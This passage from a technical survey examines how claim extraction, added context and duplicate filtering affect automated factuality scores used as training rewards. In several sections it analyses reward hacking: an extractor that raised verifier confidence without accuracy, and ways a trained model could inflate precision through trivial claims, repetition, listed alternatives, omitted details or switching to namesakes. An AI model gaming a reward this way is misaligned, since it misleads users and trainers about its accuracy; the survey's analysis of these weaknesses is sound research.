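The deleted claims can't account for the whole rise. With the WiCE prompt, the filter removed 0.2 of 20.2 claims per biography. If all the removed claims were unsupported, pooled precision would rise from 33.0% to 33.3%, but the published average rose to 37.2%. The data include refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", and the treatment of refusals and short biographies probably explains much of the difference.

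The choice among reasonable prompts therefore has little effect on comparisons between models, though a bad extractor has a large one. The study's averages are less reassuring for rewards, because a reward compares answers to the same prompt. An average over 500 biographies can stay at 33.0 while many pairs of answers change order, as the two Curie answers do. Wanner and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

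Claim size can also vary within a single reward. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared how ChatGPT and human annotators split 277 sentences. Both produced the same number of claims for 211 sentences, while ChatGPT produced more for 48 and fewer for 18. As with missed claims, a model could exploit such differences only if they were consistent, for example if an extractor always split certain kinds of sentence more finely.

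### What splitting loses

Small claims show where an error is and allow partial credit. Under the seven-claim split, the claim about 1910 fails but the answer still gets credit for saying that Curie won the Chemistry prize, whereas the four-claim split puts the prize and the year in one claim, so they fail together. Smaller claims also give a more precise target for training methods that reward or penalise individual parts of an answer.

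The main drawback of splitting is that it can remove the relation between two facts. For example, "Curie moved to Paris because she had won a Nobel Prize" is false because she moved years before she won the prize. But she did both, so the sentence scores 2/2 when split into two claims and 0/1 when kept whole.

This problem is common in medicine, where a laboratory value may mean little without its reference range and a treatment that is right for most patients may be wrong for a particular one. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups small claims back into larger ones called snippets. It starts with 276 answers to medical questions, which an earlier project had split into 5,755 atomic claims that physicians labeled true or false. Annotators merged these into 2,524 snippets by joining claims that list the properties of one thing, claims in a causal or conditional chain,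 and conclusions with the findings that justify them.

On this dataset and two others, checking snippets identified false statements as well as or better than checking atomic claims. Among the merged types, causal and conditional chains gained the most. The gains came mostly with long answers and strong verifiers. Snippets also needed 24% to 73% fewer verifier calls, although the total cost fell only when the grouping step was cheap.

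After merging, 970 of Iqbal and colleagues' 2,524 snippets still contain a single atomic claim. Their guidelines keep a false claim separate when true claims about the same subject surround it, because a verifier might otherwise miss it and accept the whole group. In a reward, this mistake would be worse than losing a relation between claims, because the model would get full credit for a plain factual error.

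Splitting can also damage claims by removing names, dates or qualifiers. Molecular claims address this problem by including just enough context to be understood alone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports that none of the work it covers gives a criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

### Whether smaller claims give better verdicts

Researchers often justify splitting a text by arguing that a verifier judges short claims more reliably than long texts. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested this in *Decomposition Dilemmas* by checking texts both whole and split. They split the texts with the extraction prompts of VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore, gathered evidence separately for each claim, and combined the verifier's claim scores into one verdict per text. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and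 the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores about 50.

| Text and verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia sentences, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

FActScore's prompt produces the most claims, 3.9 per Wikipedia sentence and 8.7 per ChatGPT answer, and it does worst when paired with the better verifier for each kind of text. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps with weak verifiers and long texts but tends to hurt with strong verifiers and short texts. The evidence that splitting hurts is stronger than the evidence that it helps. AlignScore, the weak verifier, gains at most about two points on the Wikipedia sentences and stays close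 to guessing, while MiniCheck loses nearly nine points with FActScore's prompt. However, VeriScore's moderate split improves GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy, so splitting doesn't always hurt strong verifiers.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, which falls as k rises. For the whole text, with complexity k₀ and a chance e of misleading evidence, the overall accuracy is

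A(k₀)(1 − e).

After splitting, each claim has a lower complexity k₁, but the extractor makes errors at a rate E₁, and errors in the evidence accumulate over several searches to E₂:

A(k₁)(1 − E₁)(1 − E₂).

Suppose for simplicity that e is zero. If splitting raises a weak verifier's accuracy from 60% to 90%, it helps overall as long as the combined error stays below a third. If it raises a strong verifier's accuracy only from 85% to 90%, the combined error must stay below 6%. These numbers are invented. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms, but they did test the trade-off by varying both sides of it.

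In one experiment, researchers assembled texts of one to nine sentences from chatbot answers. They either left each text whole or had GPT-4o split it into a fixed number of claims, from two to nine. They scored the results by F1, which combines how many of the relevant texts the system finds with how often the texts it picks are relevant. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 unsplit to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences.

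That result would favour claims about as large as a sentence, much larger than FActScore aims for. But some of the harm may come from poor splitting rather than from small claims themselves. Hu and colleagues sorted the errors into four types: missing context (including lost relations between facts), ambiguity, excessive splitting, and altered meaning. FActScore's prompt split excessively more often, while VeriScore's more often left out context. When a model reviewed FActScore's claims for these errors and revised them, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers with GPT-4o-mini rose from 57.9 to 67.0, above the 65.3 for unsplit text.

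Other tests also find no consistent benefit from splitting claims into atomic facts. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced one of these verifiers, reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised checkers, with two to four times the computation.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that whether splitting a claim into smaller ones helps depends on the evidence supplied. On Twitter rumours, splitting raised F1 from 0.564 to 0.627 when each small claim came with its own matching evidence. When the full evidence was repeated for every claim, the gain was small and not statistically significant. On another dataset, splitting with repeated evidence lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. The gain with matching evidence is a best case, because the prompt also gave the correct label for each small claim.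 Without those labels, F1 was 0.549, lower than with no splitting.

All of these experiments except Iqbal and colleagues' use a single verdict on a whole text, which tests splitting more harshly than a factuality reward does. One wrongly rejected claim can change the verdict on a long text from supported to unsupported, but it changes a precision reward by only 1/T. The experiments are therefore better evidence that splitting introduces errors than of how much those errors would harm training.

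### Training an extractor to suit its verifier

If the best claim size depends on the verifier, an extractor could learn that size. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) call their method for doing this dynamic decomposition in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*. They measure size by atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2. They built claims of up to sixteen facts by repeatedly merging human-written atomic facts in pairs.

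Lu and colleagues then measured the verifier's confidence at each claim size, defined as the absolute difference between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama-3-8B was most confident on single facts, an older Llama model on pairs, and a small T5 model on groups of four. They conclude that each verifier has its own best size. The evidence for this is weak for the T5 model, whose confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all sizes.

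Dynamic decomposition starts with the whole text. A small network decides whether to split a claim, and a large language model then splits it in two if needed. This repeats on the new claims until the network decides to split none of them. The network's reward for each split is the average confidence on the new claims minus the confidence on the old one. Lu and colleagues used confidence because nobody had labelled the new claims as true or false, and because confidence and accuracy were strongly correlated in their data (0.88).

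For texts of two or four facts, confidence was on average 0.07 higher than with fixed prompts. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on texts from the search assistant Perplexity, but did not rise on texts from ChatGPT. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the network optimised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy, which they attribute to the verifier's limited ability. They understate the problem for four-fact ChatGPT texts, where accuracy with retrieved evidence was 0.652, compared with 0.844 for FActScore's prompt, even though confidence was slightly higher. This is reward hacking, because the extractor learned to split texts in ways that raised the verifier's confidence without improving its accuracy.

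In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to extract claims, using correct labels. For each sentence, the model finds checkable content, makes it understandable on its own, identifies relations such as cause or comparison, and then writes the claims. They first trained it to imitate about 13,700 examples from a model fifty times its size, then trained it with GRPO on about 2,300 texts with known labels.

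The GRPO reward has three equally weighted parts. One checks the output format. Another has a language model judge each claim against a checklist, for example whether the claim keeps its necessary qualifiers and adds nothing new. The third depends on the verifier's verdict:

1 − (p̄ − ℓ)².

Here p̄ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the verifier gives the claims, and ℓ is 1 if the text is supported and 0 if it isn't. The formula penalizes a wrong verdict more when the verifier is confident. The table shows averages over six test settings. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts.

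| Extractor | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.66 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the four-step prompt, untrained | 7.75 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after the full training | 8.14 | 71.8 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.33 | 69.8 |
| FActScore prompt | 22.92 | 65.5 |

Medium-sized claims do best, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The extractors differ in their prompts and training, and dynamic decomposition ran with its original models, which differ from those used for the others. Long chatbot answers also raise FActScore's average claim count, because its prompt extracts about 73 claims from each. Comparing VeriScore with the trained extractor is more informative, because they produce nearly the same number of claims. Their scores differ by two points, so better-written claims improved the verdicts even at a similar size.

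On long chatbot answers, dynamic decomposition, which produced very large claims, correctly identified 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search for a broad claim rarely finds the source that contradicts one of its details. A factuality reward with this weakness would give the maximum score to most answers that contain errors.

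Magomere and colleagues also trained a version without the imitation stage or the checklist, using only the format and verifier rewards. It extracted fewer, larger claims than the untrained model. On the Perplexity texts, which resembled the training data, the number of claims fell from 2.0 to 1.5 and macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7. On ChatGPT answers to general knowledge questions, the number of claims fell from 5.1 to 3.4 and macro-F1 fell from 68.6 to 64.9. The full method kept the claims small and reached a macro-F1 of 73.2 on the Perplexity texts and 67.2 on the general knowledge questions, where it was still slightly worse than the untrained model.

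Both methods train the extractor to help a verifier judge a given text. A factuality reward also needs to weigh facts consistently across answers, and adapting claim size to the verifier can make the weights uneven. If the extractor splits difficult passages finely and leaves easy ones whole, difficult passages count for more in S/T. If the extractor also keeps learning while the answering model trains, the same answer can earn different rewards at different points in training. Freezing the extractor prevents that change, but difficult passages can still count for more.

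### Checking large claims and counting small facts

A verifier can check larger claims than the units the score counts. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) extracts each claim as a core statement with optional qualifiers, such as a time, a place or a cause. The verifier checks the claim with all its qualifiers and marks the parts that are wrong. For scoring, the core and each qualifier count as separate units, and the score is the fraction of distinct units that are supported.

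In the Curie answer, the claim about the Chemistry prize has a core (she won it) and a qualifier (1910). The verifier checks both together and rejects only the year. The four claims contain seven units, so the answer scores 6/7, as it does with minimal claims. In the sentence about moving to Paris because of a Nobel Prize, the core would be the move, and the prize would be its cause. That sentence would score 1/2, between the 2/2 of split claims and the 0/1 of the whole sentence.

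Liu and colleagues tested the score on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already labelled for FActScore. With their main model, it differed from the human score by an average of 0.082 when they counted the parts of each claim separately, and 0.092 when they counted each claim as a whole. Counting by parts was also closer to the human score with four other models. However, the test favours small units because the human score is itself a share of atomic facts. The results show that counting by parts more closely reproduces FActScore's measure of accuracy, but not whether readers would agree with that measure.

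On short claims with evidence supplied, checking the original claim directly still worked best overall. For the largest Qwen model tested, F1 was 86.2 without splitting and 85.9 with TriQua. For a smaller one, it was 87.6 without splitting and 83.5 with TriQua. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to excessive strictness, since this test rejects the whole claim if any part is rejected. A reward that gives partial credit would be less affected by this strictness.

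If the TriQua score were used as a reward, a model would gain nothing by rewriting an answer in shorter sentences, because the number of units would stay the same. The model would still have an incentive to guess details such as dates, because a date counts as its own unit.

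## Deciding how much context each claim should carry

Splitting the Curie answer into its smallest claims produces pieces such as "She won it in 1903". A verifier can't judge that sentence alone, because it doesn't identify the person or the prize. Adding those details from the rest of the answer is called decontextualization. A claim can match the wrong evidence if it has too little context, but adding too much puts several facts back into one claim, so one false detail causes the true ones to be rejected too.

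FActScore's extractor skips this step. Song and colleagues point out that it turned a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty into claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game". That does limited harm when the verifier has the right person's Wikipedia article, but a reward based on web search needs the name in the claim.

### Errors in both directions

A verifier may reject a true claim that lacks context. In one test, a verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted it when "She" was replaced with "Susan Sarandon". Amatya and colleagues note that a true claim without retrieved support gets the same label as a false one, so the reward treats it as a mistake.

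Missing context can also make a false claim pass, because evidence about someone else supports it. In an example from *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024), a text wrongly credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Evidence about an athlete of the same name makes the claim look true.

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) measured how much such mix-ups can inflate a score. They collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, gave language models five retrieved passages per name, and asked for a biography. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of an American football figure. Every claim in the biography has a supporting page, so it gets a FActScore of 100% even though the person it describes never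 existed.

The corrected score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the group against that page alone. Annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies per model.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |

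Llama falls behind Tulu because it tends to copy sentences from the passages without distinguishing the people they describe. The reversal depends on human labels, since Llama's automatic FActScore was already slightly lower than Tulu's (95.3 against 95.8). Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, so the gaps are probably larger than they would be for ordinary questions.

D-FActScore needs evidence already sorted by person, such as Wikipedia pages rather than web search results. Amatya and colleagues tried a similar restriction when they rechecked biography claims against the subject's own Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points, and the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Some of the lost support may have come from pages about namesakes, but Wikipedia articles also leave out many true details, and the comparison can't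 show how much of the drop each caused.

### Making a sentence stand alone

In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) defined the task for Wikipedia sentences. The rewritten sentence must make sense on its own and be true under exactly the same conditions as the original in context. For example, a rewrite of "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" must name both the Croatian football team and the World Cup.

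The definition covers only what a sentence states, not what it implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, replying with the sentence about the 2018 final implies that it hasn't. A rewrite may lose that implication, so a reward built on such rewrites can't penalise an answer that misleads only by implication.

Annotators replaced pronouns and vague noun phrases, completed names, removed connecting words such as "therefore", and added phrases such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". They could also add background to help the reader. Of 11,290 training sentences, 60% needed such edits, 31% already stood alone, and 9% relied too heavily on the surrounding text for small edits to work. These figures come from fairly easy material, since Choi and colleagues left out plot summaries and found in a pilot study that news and literary text were much harder than encyclopedia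 articles.

Annotators often rewrote the same sentence in different but valid ways. For example, one expanded "the competition" to "the American Baking Competition", while another added that it was a reality television series. The difference hardly matters to a reader, but when the claims are used to compute a reward, the second version gives the verifier an extra fact to check.

A claim may need more context than a name. *MedScore* (2025), which deals with medical answers, describes claims that lose a condition or modifier when an extractor splits them too far. Suppose an answer says that a fever needs urgent care in a baby under three months old. The claim "A fever needs urgent care" contains no pronoun and is easy to understand, but it no longer applies only to young babies.

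### Molecular Facts: enough context and no more

Gunjal and Durrett make two demands of a rewritten claim. The first is decontextuality, which means that the claim must mean on its own what it meant in the answer. The second is minimality. Among the rewrites m that meet the first demand, the best one maximises

|E(m)|,

where E(m) is the set of documents that support every part of m. They call a claim that meets both demands a molecular fact.

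"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" identifies the right person, and most documents about her would confirm the description. Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her too, but fewer documents mention both. For the same reason, "rugby player" is a better description of Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys".

Their procedure uses two calls to GPT-4 Turbo. In the first, the model identifies the claim's main subject, generates a list of other people or things with that name, and specifies what kind of detail would separate them, such as occupation or year of birth. If it lists no namesakes, it specifies no detail. In the second call, it takes a detail of that kind from the answer and adds it to the claim. For example, a claim that "he" hosted a CBS programme becomes one about "Charles Osgood, the commentator", because there is also a psychologist called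 Charles Osgood.

The procedure never counts documents, so minimality depends on the model's guess about what documents usually mention. It also assumes that each claim contains only one ambiguous name. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) criticizes the procedure for forcing the model to resolve every ambiguity and for relying on the model's memory, which may be wrong.

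#### The test on ambiguous names

Gunjal and Durrett tested the procedure on 726 labelled claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. They gave the verifier, AlignScore, the Wikipedia pages of several people with the same name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, relied on the right person's page. They also tested a simple rewriting prompt and SAFE's revision prompt for comparison.

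| Claims | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Words per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, no context added | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

The verifier caught the most unsupported claims when they were written as molecular claims, but it still accepted 61% of them. The lead over the simple prompt was five points, or only about six claims, since the accuracies imply that about 116 of the 726 claims were unsupported. The simple prompt did better across all claims. The main evidence for molecular claims is therefore a manual check of 25 rewrites per method, in which 13 molecular claims had the right amount of context, compared with 4 from the simple prompt and 6 from SAFE's prompt.

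A factuality reward uses only the verdict, not which page the verifier based it on. Counting only wrong verdicts in Gunjal and Durrett's error breakdown gives nearly the same total for atomic claims (14.2% of all claims) and molecular claims (14.6%). Switching from atomic to molecular claims lowered wrong acceptances from 12.4% to 9.8% but raised wrong rejections from 1.8% to 4.8%.

Added context did make the average score more accurate, because the two errors balanced better. About 84% of the claims were actually supported, while the verifier accepted about 95% of the atomic claims and 89% of the molecular ones. The number of wrong verdicts did not fall, however. The more accurate average helps when comparing models by their averages, but it is less useful for a reward.

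Rewriting claims to add context works worst where an answer switches from one person to another with the same name without saying so. In a version of the test with GPT-3.5, accuracy fell sharply at those points for every method, and the simple and SAFE prompts did worse than adding no context. A rewrite that takes its details from the answer will attach the first person's description to the second person's facts. Rewrites based on correct identities from Wikipedia did much better, but those identities aren't always available when computing a reward.

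#### When added context is too much

A second experiment measured the opposite problem, claims given too much context. Gunjal and Durrett started with 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and looked for rewrites that had added another fact from the same answer. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about "the 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album". They then had a language model write an article that supported the answer's other facts but didn't mention that the album was a compilation. If the original claim passed and the rewrite failed, a correct fact had been rejected because the rewrite attached an unconfirmed one.

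After removing cases where the addition was necessary, they judged that this happened to 9.6% of the claims under the simple prompt and 1.7% under SAFE's. FActScore's prompt produces about 33 claims per biography. At that number, roughly three claims per biography would be affected with the simple prompt, and one in every two biographies with SAFE's. The experiment didn't include the molecular procedure, so its rate is unknown.

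### Splitting before or after adding context

Adding context to a claim partly undoes the splitting. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a text that describes Quentin Tarantino as one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The claim "He was a director" is true of Tarantino, but adding context turns it into the false claim that he was an influential 1930s director.

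Adding context before splitting sentences into claims can make the score count the same claim twice. For example, if two sentences about Tarantino both gain the description "American filmmaker", each yields the claim that he is an American filmmaker. Splitting can also remove the added context from the other claims.

Wanner and her co-authors compared both orders on the biographies from Wanner's earlier study of claim size. They split the text with that study's Russell-style prompt and added context with the Molecular Facts procedure. They also wrote a single prompt, DnD, that returns each small claim along with a version that has context added.

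The proposed remedy, DnDScore, gives the verifier the reference article and the claim in context, but asks only whether the small claim is true. In one example, a biography says that the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career. The version in context adds another wrestler's name as his alias, so it fails when checked alone. DnDScore uses that version only to identify who "he" is, and accepts the small claim.

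| Claims | Number per biography | FActScore | DnDScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0 | 41.5 |
| Split, then add context | 43.5 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
| Add context, then split | 45.5 | 44.6 | 61.5 |
| DnD, small claims | 36.0 | 35.9 | 51.6 |
| DnD, claims in context | 36.0 | 47.7 | – |

(For split-only claims, DnDScore uses the original sentence as context. In the second row, it judges the small claims and uses their rewritten versions as context.)

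Adding context raised the average FActScore by 12 to 13 points, whereas changing claim size in Wanner's earlier study moved it by at most 2.3 points across all the prompts. The score rose even though the verifier was already given the name of each biography's subject. When Wanner and colleagues compared DnD's small claims with the same claims in context, 16.3% of verdicts changed from false to true and 3.3% from true to false. Almost half of the changes to true involved a replaced pronoun. Adding context before splitting produced two more claims per biography, some of them repeats, and this method's FActScore fell to 40.9 when a filter called Core removed duplicates.

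The study has no human labels for these verdicts, so a higher score doesn't show that the verifier became more accurate. The verifier may have become more lenient, because DnDScore's prompt includes the claim in context, which comes from the answer under test and usually contains the small claim. A verifier that treats this context as established will accept the small claim regardless of what the reference article contains.

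Two results fit that suspicion. When DnDScore judged DnD's small claims, 16.5% of verdicts changed to true and only 0.5% to false. The largest rise, from 44.6 to 61.5, occurred with claims that had received their context before the split, so unresolved pronouns can explain little of it. That version also changed the ranking of the models, although a caption in the paper describes the ranking as stable. ChatGPT dropped from second place under FActScore to fourth, behind Alpaca 65B and InstructGPT.

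DnD's rewrites have their own weakness, which is that some don't follow from the source text. Metropolitansky and Larson found that 89.1% of DnD's claims did, compared with 99.2% of VeriScore's. One of the worked examples in DnD's prompt contains this error, rewriting the claim that the astronaut Michael Collins was a test pilot as a claim that he was the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11.

### How added context multiplies an error

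The Curie answer has seven minimal claims and one error, the date of the Chemistry prize. If the extractor replaces pronouns with names and adds no other context, the answer scores 6/7. The table shows the results of other choices on the same text.

| Context added | Score |
|---|---|
| Names only | 6/7 |
| The false date, to the claim that Curie won the Chemistry prize | 5/7 |
| The false date, to every claim | 0/7 |
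| True details, to the claim about 1910, and the verifier overlooks the date | 7/7 |
| "The physicist", to the second sentence before splitting | 7/8 |

In the third row, even the claim about her profession fails, because it now reads "Marie Curie, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910, was a physicist". DnDScore's method would keep the score at 6/7 in the second and third rows if the verifier judges only the small claim.

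True context has the opposite effect. Suppose the claim about 1910 becomes "Marie Curie, the physicist from Warsaw who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910". Most of that sentence matches the evidence, so a careless verifier may accept all of it, including the wrong year. Iqbal and colleagues kept false claims out of larger groups of true ones for the same reason. The last row gains a point even with a careful verifier, because the extractor counts Curie's profession twice.

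Extractors do repeat context, although attaching a false date to every claim is an extreme case. In DnD's worked example about Michael Collins, six of the thirteen rewritten claims contain the phrase "the retired American astronaut and test pilot". If an answer had wrongly called him retired, a strict verifier would reject all six.

### What a model in training can learn from this

A detail counts for more in the reward when the extractor repeats it across claims. In the second row of the table, correcting the date raises the score from 5/7 to 7/7, twice the gain it would bring if the date appeared in only one claim. Omitting the date raises the score by the same amount.

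The effect on the decision to include a detail follows from the same arithmetic as before. Take an answer with S supported claims out of T. The model considers adding a detail that has probability q of being right. The extractor turns the detail into a claim of its own and also attaches it to k of the supported claims. If the detail is right, the answer has S + 1 supported claims, and if it is wrong, a strict verifier leaves S − k. Expected precision is then

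[S + q − k(1 − q)] / (T + 1),

which exceeds S/T exactly when

q > (S/T + k) / (1 + k).

When k = 0, the threshold reduces to S/T, the answer's precision. If the extractor attaches the detail to three other claims, the threshold rises from 75% to 94% for an answer with a precision of 75%, and from 35% to 84% for one with a precision of 35%. A model whose confidence in the detail falls between the old and new thresholds now scores higher on average by leaving it out.

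Extractors most often repeat the details that identify a person, such as occupation, nationality and year of birth. A reward of this kind therefore discourages a model from stating those details unless it is nearly certain of them. If the model leaves them out, the extractor has less context to add to the remaining claims, which become easier to confuse with facts about another person with the same name.

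Writing style may also affect the score. If an extractor leaves pronouns unresolved, an answer that repeats "Marie Curie" in every sentence should score higher than one that uses "she", although both contain the same facts. This is an inference, because Wanner and colleagues compared two versions of each claim, not two versions of each answer. In their data, adding context changed verdicts from false to true five times as often as from true to false, so repeating names should raise scores on balance. It can lower them when a claim is false. For example, the verifier accepted a claim that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor but rejected it once the sitcom was named.

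An extractor that resolves references well would remove most of this incentive. VeriScore's extractor can usually identify the subject of a biography from the question and the neighbouring sentences. It may still fail to identify a prize or an organisation that the answer last named five sentences earlier, so a model could gain by repeating those names.

Training could also teach a model to write about a better-documented namesake, because claims about the namesake are more likely to be supported. Amatya and colleagues give examples from a model they trained with the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote that the user might mean the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and described her career instead. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple. The factuality part of the reward was 0.67 for the first answer and 0.84 for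 the second. Better decontextualization would not have lowered either score, because the claims already named the people and places they were about.

These selected examples don't show that training caused the habit. The recheck against each subject's own Wikipedia article is a broader test, because that article should give little support to facts about other people. If the trained model had relied on namesakes more than the untrained one, the recheck should have hurt its score more. Instead, the trained model went from scoring slightly below the untrained model to scoring significantly above it. The run lasted only about a tenth as long as the original training, so longer training could still produce the habit.

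## Removing repeated and trivially true claims

A claim can be a sensible size, include enough context and pass verification, and still add no new information. Suppose we leave the wrong date in the Curie answer and add that she was a scientist, that she worked in science and that she was a person. All three added claims are true, so the score rises from 3/4 to 6/7.

A filter that catches one kind of uninformative claim can miss others. Each addition in the table raises the original score from 3/4 to 4/5.

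| Kind | Added claim | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Marie Curie was a physicist | The wording is identical |
| Paraphrase | Marie Curie worked as a physicist | Each claim implies the other |
| Implied claim | Marie Curie was a scientist | An earlier claim implies it, but not the reverse |
| Trivial claim | Marie Curie was a person | It is true of anyone who could be the subject |
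| Listed alternative | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | It contradicts the claim about 1910 |

Repeating a claim is a riskier way for a model to earn reward than making trivial claims. If the repeated claim is false, every copy counts as false, so the model needs at least one reliable fact about its subject. Trivial claims earn reward even when the model has no information about the person it is describing.

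When an answer's precision is low, a model can raise it by listing alternatives. If the model can narrow a date down to m years, stating all of them adds one supported claim and m − 1 unsupported ones, which raises precision whenever 1/m exceeds S/T, the precision of the rest of the answer. For example, take an answer with 7 supported claims out of 20 and a date that is equally likely to be either of two years. Stating one year gives an expected precision of 0.357, while stating both gives 0.364, even though the two claims contradict each other.

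### Repeats that come from the extractor

Some repeats come from the extractor rather than the answering model. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for the club Corinthians and won two trophies there. TriQua's extractor may attach the club to both trophies, and the score would then count the club twice, making four units from three pieces of information. If only the club were wrong, the sentence would score 2/4 with the repeat and 2/3 without it.

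TriQua counts repeated units once. When Liu and colleagues turned this step off, the average distance from the human scores grew by 0.003 to 0.006 with all five of their models. The effect is small, and it comes from ordinary ChatGPT biographies that nobody had padded.

VeriScore does not remove repeated claims. Amatya and colleagues show four claims from a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, two of which are identical except that one says "a community leader" and the other "an community leader". VeriScore accepted both and rejected one of the other two, giving a score of 3/4. Counting the duplicates once would give 2/3.

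Because extractors create repeats, a reward should usually drop them from both S and T. Counting them only in T would give the padded Curie answer 3/7 and discourage padding more strongly, but it would also penalize a model for repeats the extractor created. Without the repeats, the padded and original answers both score 3/4, so neither gets an advantage in a training group containing only those two.

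### How Core selects claims

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that runs between the extractor and the verifier. It accepts claims from any extractor and sends the verifier only those that are informative and don't overlap.

Core first uses an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text must be true if another is, to find overlapping claims. It compares every pair of claims in both directions. That takes 1,056 comparisons for 33 claims, which is about how many FActScore's prompt extracts from a biography. The classifier is small, and the comparisons can run in parallel. The classifier also checks whether each claim follows from the passage it came from.

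Core then gives each claim a weight for informativeness, measured against a list of trivial claims. The list for biographies has nine entries, including that the subject is a person, breathes, exists, is famous and has some abilities. A second model estimates p(c|h), the probability that claim c is true given a trivial claim h. The weight is

w(c) = min over h of −log p(c|h).

If knowing that Curie is famous makes it 99% probable that she was a person, the claim "Curie was a person" has a weight of at most 0.01. If the highest probability that any listed claim gives to "Curie was a physicist" is 5%, its weight is 3.0. (These probabilities are invented.) A user can write the list by hand or have a language model generate one for another subject area.

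A claim with a weight just above zero would still survive if it overlapped with nothing else. Core therefore subtracts a small constant from every weight, which makes the weights of the most trivial claims negative. As a further safeguard, a standard entailment model looks for claims that follow directly from the list, and Core excludes those too. (The formula printed for this safeguard in the paper's appendix has the condition reversed, so it would exclude the informative claims.)

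Finally, Core solves an optimization problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if it keeps claim i and 0 if it doesn't. Core maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to two constraints:

- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i
- Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ 0, where pᵢ is p − 1 if the source passage entails claim i, and p if it doesn't

Under the first constraint, Core can't keep two claims if verifying one would settle the other. The second requires that at least a share p of the kept claims be faithful to the text. With p at 0.8, for example, Core can keep one unfaithful claim for every four faithful ones, which allows for some mistakes by the entailment model. The verifier checks only the kept claims, and each counts equally in the score.

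In the padded Curie answer, "physicist" entails "scientist", "worked in science" and "person", and those three also overlap with one another, so Core can keep only one of the four. It keeps "physicist", which has the largest weight, along with the claims about her birth and her two prizes. The score returns to 3/4.

### Why equal weights fail

Without the weights, Core would simply keep as many non-overlapping claims as possible. Jiang and colleagues show the problem with a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, from which an extractor produces four claims:

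- He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969.
- He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.
- He was the Command Module Pilot.
- He was a pilot.

Each claim entails the ones below it, so Core can keep only one. With equal weights, all four choices are equally good, and Core may keep "He was a pilot". If the sentence had wrongly given the year as 1968, it would score 0/1 or 1/1 depending on which claim Core happened to keep. Informativeness weights favour the most specific claim, because a claim can't be more probable than something it entails.

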